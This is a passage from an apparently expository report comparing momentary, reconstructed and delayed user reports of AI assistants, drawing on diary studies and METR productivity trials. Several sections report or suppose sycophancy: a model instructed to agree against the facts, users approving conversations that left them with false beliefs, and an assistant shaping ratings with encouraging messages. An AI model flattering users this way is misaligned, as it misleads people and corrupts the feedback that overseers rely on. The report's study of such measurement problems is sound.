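In ordinary research, people answer about four in five signals. Wrzus and Neubauer (2023), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment*, pooled nearly 500 samples and found an average response rate of 79%. Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment*, reported 82% for studies of health and psychology in adults.

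These results come from volunteers, whom researchers often pay. Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt offered up to €170 per couple, depending on how many surveys they answered. They got 88% in their larger study after leaving out participants who answered less than a third of the surveys. Similarly, the 94% in Ellison and colleagues' first study covers only the 60 students who finished. Another 13 enrolled but did not complete both days of signals.

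Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*, gave 33 unpaid participants an app for recording their emotions and let them choose four reminder times a day. The app was available for an hour before and after each chosen time, but participants left 738 of the 884 scheduled prompts (83.5%) unanswered. They also made 359 entries without a prompt.

Singh and colleagues contrast a 16.5% response rate for prompts with an 88.7% rate for unprompted entries. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one unprompted entry was enough for a whole day to count as a success, while the app counted each of the four daily prompts separately. People made about 1.6 unprompted entries a day and answered about 0.7 prompts. They clearly preferred to choose the moment themselves, but this makes the entries less representative, because users who choose when to rate an assistant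 will probably do so when it has delighted or infuriated them.

Missing answers distort an average most when they depend on what is being measured. Suppose the student answers 80% of the questions, and her answers average 4 out of 5. If she skips the rest because she is stuck, and would have answered 2, her true average is 3.6. The 0.4-point error is as large as the average recall gap for negative emotions in the table. A company that used her momentary average as the standard might then attribute the error to her memory, when it came from the missing answers.

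Some of the answers people do give are careless. Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt removed 1,855 entries, 2.6% of those in their larger study, because participants had spent less than a minute on a survey that usually took almost three. They also discarded the recollections of 22 of the 508 people who completed the recall questionnaire, because 12 had left every slider where it started and ten had probably misread the annoyance question. Eisele and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Sampling Frequency and Questionnaire Length*, randomly assigned students to different numbers of signals and questions. Longer questionnaires led to more careless answering and lower response rates, while the number of signals a day made little difference. For an assistant, it therefore seems better to ask one question often than to ask ten questions rarely.

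Researchers used to be unable to tell when people had filled in their diaries. In *Patient Non-Compliance with Paper Diaries*, Stone, Shiffman and colleagues (2002) gave chronic-pain patients paper diaries in binders with hidden light sensors, which recorded when the binders were opened. The patients were supposed to make three entries a day at set times. They made 90% of the entries within 15 minutes of the set time according to the dates and times they wrote down, but only 11% according to the sensors. On about a third of the days, nobody opened the binder, though the patients handed in entries for most of those days. A comparison group with electronic diaries, which did not accept late entries, made 94% of the scheduled entries on time.

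Apps now store the time automatically, but a company that lets users fill in missed ratings later or choose the date would again make it hard to tell which ratings were made at the time.

### How being asked changes the answers

People tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout and colleagues (2018) ran field experiments that randomly assigned people to start at different times. On the same date, people answering for the first time reported more intense feelings than people who had answered before. Because the start times were random, the difference came from the questioning rather than from events in their lives. The bias was larger for feelings than for behaviour, and especially large for negative feelings.

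A company that compared the student's reports from weeks one and eight could therefore see her frustration fall even if the assistant had made no difference. The company would do better to compare users of two assistants who have answered the same number of times, or to discard the first few days.

Reactivity, a change in behaviour or feeling caused by being measured, is harder to detect because it can affect every answer. In *Intensive Momentary Reporting of Pain with an Electronic Diary*, Stone, Broderick and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned patients to report their pain three, six or twelve times a day, or not at all, and found little sign that reporting changed the pain. This result may not carry over to study habits. A student who has to say three times a day how useful her studying is may plan it better or drop an unhelpful assistant sooner. The simplest check is to send some users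 no signals and compare their exam marks and delayed ratings with those of the other users.

### Diaries and follow-ups with AI users

Few studies have collected reports from people soon after they used an AI assistant and then asked them again later. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, used an event schedule with people who turn to AI for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants filled in a 12-question form within a few hours of each such conversation and could attach the transcript. The researchers emailed reminders every two to four days and interviewed the participants at the end.

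Volpato and colleagues studied how people come to trust AI, a question well suited to diaries and interviews. Of the 32 people who started, 24 finished, writing 92 diary entries and supplying 75 transcripts. Participants needed at least three entries to qualify for the interview, and they averaged just under four. They may have had no other conversations, or they may have stopped recording once they had enough entries. Without a list of all their conversations, we cannot tell which or calculate a response rate. The study also does not produce a recall gap, because the researchers did not ask participants to rate the same conversation twice on one scale.

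Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) came closer to a paired design in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*. They randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either talk with a chatbot for about 20 minutes or only fill in questionnaires. The chatbot helped people identify and question a painful belief about the breakup. Among people who answered both times, distress on a 16-question scale had fallen a week later by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the other group.

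Directly after the session, participants said whether they had had a sudden insight during it. Seven days later, they said whether they had had one in the past week. These questions cover different periods, so a participant could truthfully answer yes to the first and no to the second. To measure a recall gap, Menzel and colleagues would have had to add one question at seven days, asking again about insight during the session.

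At seven days, 32.7% of the participants did not answer. The losses were similar in the two groups, at 34.7% with the chatbot and 30.8% without, but people in each group could have left for different reasons. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that the trial overstates the benefit if people who were disappointed or had gained little were more likely to leave.

Delayed ratings of commercial assistants have the same problem. Suppose a third of users do not answer after a week, and 60% of those who do answer say that the assistant helped. The true figure for all users could be anywhere between 40% and 73%. A company that also has ratings from the end of each session can at least check whether the users who did not answer were less satisfied at the time.

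The trial also shows how the effects of measurement can be hard to separate from the effects of the help. The chatbot group saw their distress presented as a "breakup recovery score", and the questionnaire-only group did not. Menzel and colleagues note that seeing the score may have influenced later answers. The questionnaire-only group's improvement could be natural recovery, but it could also include some of the fall that Shrout and colleagues found after people's first answers.

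### Flattery at the moment of rating

A report made at the time avoids weeks of forgetting, but the user has only just finished talking to the assistant and may still be under its influence. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people rate more and less flattering versions of one model. They instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts. A fourth had no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accurate version scored 81.9%, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering one 8.7%.

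Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned people to one of the four versions. In one experiment, 200 people discussed questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three, and as less trustworthy than the version without instructions. The quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably.

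The flattering versions did not score higher than the version without instructions, perhaps partly because that version already flattered people a good deal. On a set of questions about language research, it agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version.

These ratings may have been right. People who found the accurate version less respectful were describing how it had treated them, and they are the best judges of that. But their ratings do not measure reliability. Naveed and Fain did not ask again a week later, so their experiments cannot show whether people would have come to appreciate the accurate version.

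*Who's in Charge?*, the analysis of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues (January 2026), reports an exception to the high approval of potentially disempowering conversations mentioned earlier. Approval fell below the usual level when a conversation contained signs that the user had already acted on the advice or sent a message the assistant had drafted. It stayed high, however, among users who seemed to have adopted a false belief. This suggests that users recognize some harms once they act but not others, so delaying ratings would correct only part of the problem. Few users use the thumbs buttons, and those who do may not be typical.

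If an assistant can influence the momentary report, the recall gap alone does not show which of the two ratings is distorted. For example, users might rate a flattering assistant 4.4 at the end of each session and 4.0 a month later, and a blunt one 3.6 and then 4.0. If the momentary ratings are accurate, users later underrated the flattering assistant and overrated the blunt one. But the effect of the flattery may have worn off and the blunt advice may have turned out to be good, in which case the equal delayed ratings are the accurate ones.

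A company could ask the student about a session a few hours later instead of at its end, through a channel the assistant cannot see. She would have had time to try the advice and would still remember the session well. The company could also ask about something she can check, such as whether the formula gave the right answer when she used it. That leaves less room for flattery than a question about satisfaction, but she can only answer it if she has tried the formula.

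## Day reconstruction tested against reports made in the moment

Asking the next day is a compromise between asking at the end of a session and asking weeks later. Nobody interrupts the student while she studies, and she can cover a whole day in one sitting, but she has to answer from memory. Since 2004, psychologists have compared such answers with reports made in the moment. They have found close agreement for averages over many people, but much weaker agreement about how one person's day went from hour to hour.

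### The order of the questions

*A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (Kahneman, Krueger, Schkade and colleagues, 2004) introduced day reconstruction as a way to get much of the detail of experience sampling from a single questionnaire. *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007) followed the same procedure. Its participants came to a session on a Thursday evening and first answered general questions about themselves and how satisfied they were with their lives. They then wrote a diary of Wednesday as a series of episodes, noting what happened in each and when it began and ended. After finishing the diary, they went back through the episodes, chose from menus what they had been doing and with whom, and rated how happy, tense or tired they had felt.

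If someone asks the student how she felt while studying yesterday, she can answer without recalling any of it, by reasoning that studying for exams is stressful and so she must have been stressed. Once she has written "regression exercises in the library, 10:15 to 11:30" in her diary, she has a particular morning to think about. In Robinson and Clore's terms, the diary should bring back episodic memories before anyone asks about her feelings.

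Writing the diary first also keeps people from concentrating on the most memorable events, according to *As cold as a fish?*, a personality study that used the method. They have to write entries for the uneventful parts of the day too. Participants know they won't have to show the diary to anyone, so they have less reason to leave things out.

Even so, the student may not remember the feeling itself. If she recalls the library but not her mood there, she can infer it from what she believes about libraries.

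Episodes are also long compared with most uses of an AI assistant. The women in the 2004 study described an average of 14.1 episodes covering 15.4 hours, or about 66 minutes per episode. In *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, Cobb and Gross reproduce the usual instructions, which describe episodes as typically lasting between 15 minutes and two hours. People would usually include a ten-minute session with an assistant in a longer episode, such as "studying". A company would have to ask them to list each session separately, however short.

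### What the first study could show

Kahneman and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 909 employed women in Texas. The answers closely matched established results from experience sampling. For example, the women's feelings rose and fell over the day in much the same pattern as in an earlier study whose participants reported their feelings when signaled.

But the earlier results came from other people on other days. The match showed that a questionnaire about yesterday can reproduce the average course of a day, but not that any of the 909 women had remembered her own day correctly. If half of them remembered the afternoon as better than it was and the other half as worse, the errors would cancel. The averages could match even if nobody remembered anything. Most people correctly believe that evenings with friends are more pleasant than mornings at work, so answers based entirely on that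 belief would produce a realistic pattern.

Dockray and colleagues (2010) asked 94 women who worked at University College London to report their feelings during a working day and a leisure day, and to reconstruct those feelings afterwards. The two methods produced very similar profiles for both kinds of day. According to *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect*, average happiness was identical at almost all times of day, and correlations between the methods ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. These between-person correlations indicate how far the women who reported feeling happiest at the time were also the happiest in their reconstructions.

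This comparison calls for caution because the women used paper diaries. The pain patients with sensors in their binders made most of their paper entries at the wrong time. If some of the women also filled in missed entries later, they were answering from memory with both methods, which could make the two agree more than they should.

The other reason is that the figures include a correction for random error. Random error in either measure makes two measures look less closely related than they are, and researchers can estimate the underlying correlation with this formula:

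corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If day reconstruction and momentary reports both had a reliability of 0.64, correlations of 0.58 to 0.90 after correction for random error would correspond to observed correlations of about 0.37 to 0.58. The corrected correlations are the right ones for deciding whether two methods measure the same thing. A company has only uncorrected ratings, so it should expect the lower agreement.

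### The same day of the week, two weeks later

The 0.64 figure comes from Krueger and Schkade, who measured how stable the answers are. They had 229 employed women from around Austin, Texas, reconstruct two Wednesdays two weeks apart. For each episode, they subtracted the average rating of three unpleasant feelings (tense, depressed and angry) from the average rating of three pleasant ones (happy, friendly and calm). They weighted the results by episode length to get one score for the day, which they called net affect.

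The women's scores for the two Wednesdays correlated at 0.64. This was slightly higher than the 0.59 for a standard question about life satisfaction, even though life satisfaction should hardly change in two weeks and one Wednesday can differ a lot from another. Frustration was the least stable single feeling, at 0.48. Feeling competent, perhaps the closest to finding one's work useful, reached 0.64.

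Krueger and Schkade also averaged net affect across all the women who had done the same activity, such as commuting or preparing food. Across 22 activities, the averages for the two Wednesdays correlated at 0.96. Commuting averaged 2.19 on the first Wednesday and 2.22 on the second, and working averaged 2.07 and 2.02. The averages for less common activities changed more. Shopping, which fewer than a hundred women had done on either day, rose from 2.55 to 3.18.

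Stable answers are not necessarily accurate. A woman who thinks of herself as cheerful could fill in both questionnaires from that belief and get nearly the same score twice. Krueger and Schkade estimated that only about 1% of the agreement between the two days came from the women having done similar things. Most of it came from lasting differences between the women, but their design could not separate differences in how the women felt from differences in how they remembered feeling or how they used the scale.

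Reconstructing more days reduces only random error. If errors on different days are unrelated, the average of four days would have a reliability of about 0.88. Averaging would not remove a habit of remembering every day as a little better than it was.

### Both methods for the same moments

The strictest test compares a report made at 3 p.m. with what the same person says the next day about 3 p.m. Lucas, Wallsworth and colleagues (2020) ran this test in two studies in *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method (DRM) and the Experience*. Participants gave reports when signalled during the day and then reconstructed the same day. In the second study, they also said how they generally expected different situations to affect their mood.

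The two methods agreed closely on the total time people spent in each situation and their average feelings there. Agreement on differences between people depended on the situation. Agreement on changes within one person over the day was quite low for both feelings and situations, so people often gave two different accounts of what they had been doing at a given time.

| What researchers compared | Study | Agreement |
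|---|---|---|
| Averages by situation | Lucas and colleagues, both methods for the same moments | High |
| Averages by activity | Krueger and Schkade, day reconstruction twice | 0.96 |
| Differences between people | Dockray and colleagues, both methods for the same days | 0.58 to 0.90, corrected |
| Differences between people | Lucas and colleagues, both methods for the same moments | Varied by situation |
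| Differences between people | Krueger and Schkade, day reconstruction twice | 0.64 |
| Changes within a person | Lucas and colleagues, both methods for the same moments | Quite low |

Averages by situation agree best because they combine reports from many people. As with the 2004 averages, individual errors can cancel out, and a general belief can stand in for a memory if it is right on average.

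An average for one person combines far fewer reports, so less of the error cancels. But someone who tends to give high ratings will do so with both methods, which raises the correlation between people. If a person was in a situation only once or twice, the average for that situation includes very few reports, which may be why agreement varied.

Researchers lose both advantages when they look at changes within one person. The person's habits with the scale drop out, and each delayed rating has to match a single rating made at the time. Suppose the student rates four study sessions as 2, 4, 3 and 5 during the sessions, and as 3, 3, 4 and 4 the next day. Both sets average 3.5, so the delayed ratings would be good enough for a company that wanted her average for the day. But the two sets correlate at only 0.45, and the next day she remembers the third session as better than the second, although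 she had rated it worse at the time.

Some of the disagreement between a person's momentary reports and later ratings has nothing to do with forgetting. A momentary report covers an instant, while the rating of an episode has to sum up an hour in which the student may have been bored, stuck and relieved. Memory errors about timing also matter, because if she remembers starting the exercises half an hour later than she did, researchers will compare her 3 p.m. report with the wrong episode.

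Other comparisons have found similar results. Cobb and Gross describe one by Kim and colleagues, who found no significant difference between the two methods in the average or spread of people's ratings, although day reconstruction missed detailed changes in mood and fatigue. Han and colleagues (2019), in *Mood States and Everyday Creativity*, used both methods with company employees and found largely the same relationship between mood and creativity with each.

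Agreement might be even weaker among ordinary users. Answering signals during a day may help people remember that day when they reconstruct it later. An AI company would use day reconstruction to avoid sending signals, so its users would not have that help.

Lucas and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that expectations about how pleasant a situation is influence reconstructed ratings more than momentary ones. The diary is supposed to replace these general beliefs. Their influence may not matter much for everyday situations, because people know roughly how much they enjoy commuting. They know less about a new assistant, and an advertisement or the assistant itself may have told them what to expect. If users of one assistant expect it to be brilliant, they may reconstruct their sessions with it as better than they were. Averaging over thousands of users would not remove this error,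 because they would all make it in the same direction. This differential distortion would affect the kind of average for which day reconstruction otherwise works best.

### A small comparison of episode lengths

Cobb and Gross randomly assigned 17 participants to note their episodes when a phone signalled them, to note each episode as it ended, or to reconstruct the day afterwards. The participants recorded 157 episodes, and the average length of an episode differed significantly between the signalled group and the day-reconstruction group. They suggest that people may be less accurate about time when they reconstruct the day.

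That is plausible, but the study can't show whether it is true. Each method had only about six people, and they lived through different days. One person with a long shift at work could noticeably change a group's average, and 157 episodes from 17 people contain much less information than 157 episodes from 157 different people. Nobody recorded how long the episodes really lasted, so the difference does not show which group was wrong. The signals may even have caused the difference. They came about every 90 minutes, and people had to list everything since the last one, which could have led them to split a long afternoon into two episodes.

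The participants who reconstructed the day were not clearly more satisfied with the procedure than the others, although one of the main attractions of day reconstruction is that it avoids interruptions. The sample was small, so this finding is no firmer than the one about time.

### Rebuilding the day from a chat history

People who used an AI assistant yesterday can usually reread their conversations. The student could first write her diary without opening the app, then read yesterday's conversations, correct the times, add any sessions she had left out, and rate each episode. If she read the conversations first, she might organise her diary around them and forget the hour she spent with her textbook.

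Two studies from 2026 had people consult their chat histories, but neither asked them to reconstruct a day. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions. Afterwards, 12 of them spent up to a week going back through the relationship. They chose screenshots in response to 13 prompts, such as how it began and which conversations had been difficult, and completed a sentence about each one. Chen and Hiniker decided against daily entries because an important moment could have occurred at any time, and some of the relationships had lasted more than a year.

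This is a good way to learn what a relationship meant to someone, but it has two weaknesses as a check on a delayed rating. People chose the moments themselves and could skip any prompt, so the screenshots are not a fair sample of the conversations. Some of the sentences they were given to complete also contained part of a story. For milestone conversations, participants were asked to fill in why they "realized the relationship had changed". They could rewrite the sentence, but someone who accepts it will look for a turning point and may find one she did not notice at the time.

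*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) used chat histories in an ordinary survey to test a browser extension that warns people about doubtful chatbot replies. The participants were 45 heavy chatbot users. Before seeing any warnings, they looked over their chat history for the past month and reported how many messages they had sent a day, how important the conversations had been and how often the chatbot had responded correctly. After a week with the warnings, they answered the question about correctness again, but only for the period with the extension and without being told to look at their history. A change in the answers could therefore come from the warnings, the shorter period or the missing instruction. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute changes to the extension alone because the periods differed.

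A month is also a lot to reread. The extension recorded 3,171 chatbot replies in the first week, about 70 per person, so a typical month would contain about 300. Most people will probably skim a few conversations and rely on their general impression for the rest. Yesterday's history would contain about ten replies, which the student could read in full before rating them.

The history would show her the order of events, their times and the exact words. She may remember that the assistant explained confidence intervals well, then see that it took three attempts and that she had to point out a mistake in the first. She may also find a message of her own saying "this still makes no sense". That comes close to a momentary report, although she wrote it to get a better explanation, not to record how she felt.

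But she would still depend on memory for most of her feelings. If the third explanation worked, she may remember the first two as less frustrating than they were. The history also omits everything that happened away from the screen. Perhaps she understood confidence intervals only after a friend drew them on a napkin at lunch. Reading the history could then lead her to give the assistant too much credit, because it includes the assistant's explanation but not the friend's drawing. The diary of the whole day offers some protection against this, but only if she remembers to include the lunch.

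A full reconstruction would take too long for most users. At 45 to 75 minutes each, one a week for eight weeks would take the student six to ten hours, and Krueger and Schkade paid their participants $150 for two. Shorter versions exist. In *Validation of a Measure of Subjective Well-Being*, Miret, Caballero and colleagues (2012) interviewed 1,560 adults in Jodhpur, India, with an abbreviated version designed for population surveys. A company could shorten the procedure further by asking only about sessions with the assistant, but it would then have no record of the student's time with the textbook or the friend.

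The assistant can also influence the student's answers before she gives them. It wrote half of the history, so if it ended every session by telling her how much progress she had made, she will read that again just before she rates the session. It could also send her an encouraging message in the morning, unless the company keeps it silent until she has answered. To measure the effect of the assistant's words, the company could randomly assign some users to see the full history and others to see only the times and their own messages. If the first group rated one assistant much higher than the second did, the company would have to check whether the assistant's words had reminded users of real help or merely flattered them.

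## Work records and telemetry compared with what AI users report

A chat history shows what the student and the assistant wrote, but not how long her exercises took or whether the assistant saved her time. A company needs records of the work itself to find that out. Programmers suit such research because they work on separate tasks and their software can log what they do. The best comparison between work records and later estimates comes from the METR trial of AI coding tools mentioned earlier.

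### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task.

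For tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. For the other tasks, they had to work without generative AI. After each task, they wrote down how long they had actively worked on it, including time spent on any changes a reviewer had asked for. They usually recorded their screens as well. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

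At the end of the study, the researchers asked the developers how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. An answer of 2 meant AI had made them twice as fast, and 1 meant it had made no difference.

Before the random assignment, the developers forecast that AI would cut their completion times by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut them by 20%. But according to the times they had written down, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval +2% to +39%; METR, 2026). Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists forecasting a cut of 39% on average and 54 machine-learning specialists forecasting 38%.

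The 19% comes from a regression that takes the difficulty of each task into account:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and exp(b) − 1 is the proportional change in time. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The developers had expected the AI tasks to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. They made these forecasts before they knew which tasks they would do with AI, so the assignment could not have influenced the forecasts.

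The recall gap between the exit estimate and the task records is 39 percentage points. Given the confidence interval, it could be anywhere from 22 to 59 points, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty in the exit estimates. The gap is also an average, and about a quarter of the developers were not slower with AI, so some of them may have been right that it saved them time.

### How good the task times were

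The developers reported the task times themselves, so the trial compares two kinds of self-report, a note made for each task and a single estimate at the end. The screen recordings support the notes: for tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the developers' own times.

This match shows that the notes were good enough to measure the average effect of AI. If the developers had overstated the time for every task by a tenth, the percentage effect would have stayed the same. Individual notes may have been less accurate. For a separate analysis of how developers spent their time, the researchers labelled 128 recordings but used only 74. They excluded recordings that showed cheating, had long faults or differed from the reported time by more than 20%.

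The developers also knew which tasks they had done with AI, and this could have influenced their notes. But they believed AI was helping, so they were more likely to understate the times for those tasks than to overstate them. If they did understate them, the true slowdown would have been larger than 19%.

### Why the exit estimate was wrong

The developers may have forgotten how long their tasks took. The exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, and longer after the earlier ones. Developers may also have remembered AI's successes better than its failures. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes that Cursor generated, and one said he had "wasted at least an hour" on a problem before undoing all the AI's changes and solving it himself. The exit survey included no question about how long particular tasks had taken, so we cannot tell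 how much of the error came from forgetting task times.

The developers could also have remembered every time perfectly and still misjudged the effect of AI. Suppose a task took a developer 120 minutes with AI. If she thinks it would have taken 150 minutes without AI, she will say that AI cut the time by 20%. But if the task was typical of the trial, it would have taken only about 101 minutes without AI (120 / 1.19). Her mistake is in estimating a time she never experienced, so asking her on the same afternoon would not prevent it.

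The 150 minutes could be her original forecast. The average forecast of 24% and the average exit estimate of 20% are close, as we would expect if developers based both on the same belief about AI. Their experience gave them little reason to change that belief, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

The developers' forecasts of task times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They were not slower with AI on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most time. They could therefore judge which tasks were long and which suited AI, but they were wrong about AI's average effect. Finding that effect required comparing times across many tasks, as the researchers did.

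Some developers may have mistaken ease for speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% continued to use Cursor. The developers had also rated the effort of each task from 1 to 5. Comparing these ratings with the exit estimates could show whether the developers who found work easier with AI also overestimated its speed the most.

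Becker and colleagues cannot separate these explanations with the data they report. A company that logs task times can correct only the memory error. To correct a wrong guess about what would have happened without AI, it also needs times for comparable tasks that people did without AI.

### What had changed by 2026

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer AI tools and did not find the earlier slowdown. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

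Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger and calls the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

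The time records had become less reliable too. Some developers now gave a task to an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, and worked on something else while it ran. Suppose a developer spends five minutes writing instructions, the agent works for 40 minutes, and she then checks the result for ten. The task has taken 55 minutes but only 15 minutes of her time. She may also struggle to say how many minutes she spent on it if she kept switching between tasks. A company that wants to compare her record with a later estimate has to tell her which of the two times it means, and use the same definition for the record and the estimate.

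The recall gap in the first trial still shows that experienced people can misjudge an assistant's effect after using it for many hours. But the trial included only 16 developers, who used tools from early 2025, so we can't infer from it how large the gap is today. Users of current tools could overestimate real time savings, or even underestimate them.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Running the program shows how fast it is, so the result does not depend on anyone's memory.

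This design would also work well for testing delayed ratings. A month later, METR could ask all participants how much their model had helped and check whether the ratings for the two models differed as much as the results did. This would directly test for differential distortion, which the 2025 trial could not do because it compared AI with no AI.

### A survey about the year before

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The main questions were about the value of their work, because people can work much faster without producing much more value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in a fraction of the usual time, but the display adds little value if her project hardly needs one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.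 The medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

One of the value questions covered three dates, and the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure was therefore recalled about a year later, and the 2027 figure is a forecast.

METR considers the recalled figure of 1.3 broadly consistent with its trial, in which developers perceived a gain of about 32%. That 32% appears to be their forecast of a 24% cut in task time, since a task that takes 24% less time gets done about 1.32 times as fast (1 / 0.76). Their exit estimate corresponds to 1.25 times as fast, and the times they wrote down correspond to 0.84 times. The recalled figure is therefore close to what the developers believed and far from the speed calculated from their task times.

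However, the people in the survey were not the 16 developers, and they were asked about value rather than time. Many of them may really have gained from AI in March 2025, for example because they were working on small or unfamiliar projects. Nobody asked them at the time, so we cannot say whether they remember that month correctly. METR knew of only one study with both survey answers and experimental results for the same people on the same measure, its own early-2025 trial.

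METR has some reasons to think that people also overstated their gains in the survey. It looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see some of the work that two of them had published, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. If so, telling users about the error may reduce it, but it could also make them underestimate an assistant that helped.

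METR wants to survey the same people again to compare the gains they forecast with the gains they later report. It could also test their memory by asking additional questions. Suppose someone said in March 2026 that AI doubled the value of her work. A year later, she says AI triples it, and remembers the March 2026 figure as 1.5 times. The multiplier has doubled from 1.5 to 3 if we rely on her memory, but has risen by only half, from 2 to 3, if we use the answers she gave at the time.

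As with the student's week-one rating, METR would also have to ask her what she remembers answering in 2026, to tell a misremembered answer from a change of mind. Schwarz's warning about predictions that match later memories applies to METR's plan too, because her 2026 forecast could match her 2027 report and both could be wrong.

For such a test of memory, METR should stop counting a reported decline in AI's value between 2025 and 2026 as one of many possible signs of a careless response, because some people may really have found AI less useful over time. The current rule can hardly have affected the medians, since METR removed only ten of 359 responses and each had several signs of carelessness.

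AI developers' own employees can report much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR examined Anthropic's data and found that the benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

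One of these figures describes the productivity of individuals and the other the progress of a company's models, so comparing them does not give a recall gap. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because of this difference and partly because employees had put little effort into their answers. Outsiders can check only some of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

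### Logs from one group and opinions from another

Telemetry is data that software records automatically while people use it. A company can collect it for years without any effort from users. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of telemetry from 800 devices running JetBrains code editors. People had used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April to October 2024 on 400 of the devices, and never on the other 400. The researchers also surveyed 62 other developers, all of whom used AI for coding, about how it had changed their work.

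The survey column shows the percentages of developers who reported an increase and a decrease. The last two columns show how much the monthly count per device changed from one month to the next.

| Aspect of work | Survey: increase / decrease | What the logs counted | Trend, AI users | Trend, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82% / 3% | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Code quality | 48% / 10% | Starts of debugging | No clear trend | −0.46 |
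| Editing own code | 44% / 6% | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Use of outside code | 37% / 19% | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Switching context | 26% / 21% | Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that developers noticed little change apart from higher productivity, while the logs show changes in other parts of their work too. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because many more developers said their code editing had increased than said it had decreased, and the number of deletions did rise.

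The mismatch is clearest for context switching, where opinions were almost evenly divided even though AI users returned to the editor window more and more often. But their monthly returns rose by 6.4 each month, which adds up to only about 150 extra returns a month by the end of the two years, or roughly seven per working day. Developers could easily miss such a gradual change.

Even a large mismatch between the survey and the logs would not show that anyone misremembered, because the two covered different people. The logs also contain only rough proxies for what the survey asked about. Developers may start debugging more often because their code has more faults or because they check it more carefully. The number of characters typed is a particularly doubtful measure of productivity with AI, since a developer can accept a long block of generated code without typing it.

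The comparison between the two groups of devices also has problems. Some of the "non-users" may have used ChatGPT or another company's assistant, because the researchers selected them only for never having used JetBrains' assistant. People also chose whether to use the JetBrains assistant, and those who did may have had more code to write. The researchers fitted a single straight line to the whole two years, which began before ChatGPT was released, so they cannot say whether a developer's habits changed when she started using AI.

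To measure memory error, JetBrains would need answers from the people whose devices it logged. It could ask how often they left the editor on a typical day last month and compare each answer with that person's log. This wording would also avoid the vague term "context switching", which a developer might understand as changing projects rather than windows.

### Logs and reports from the same people

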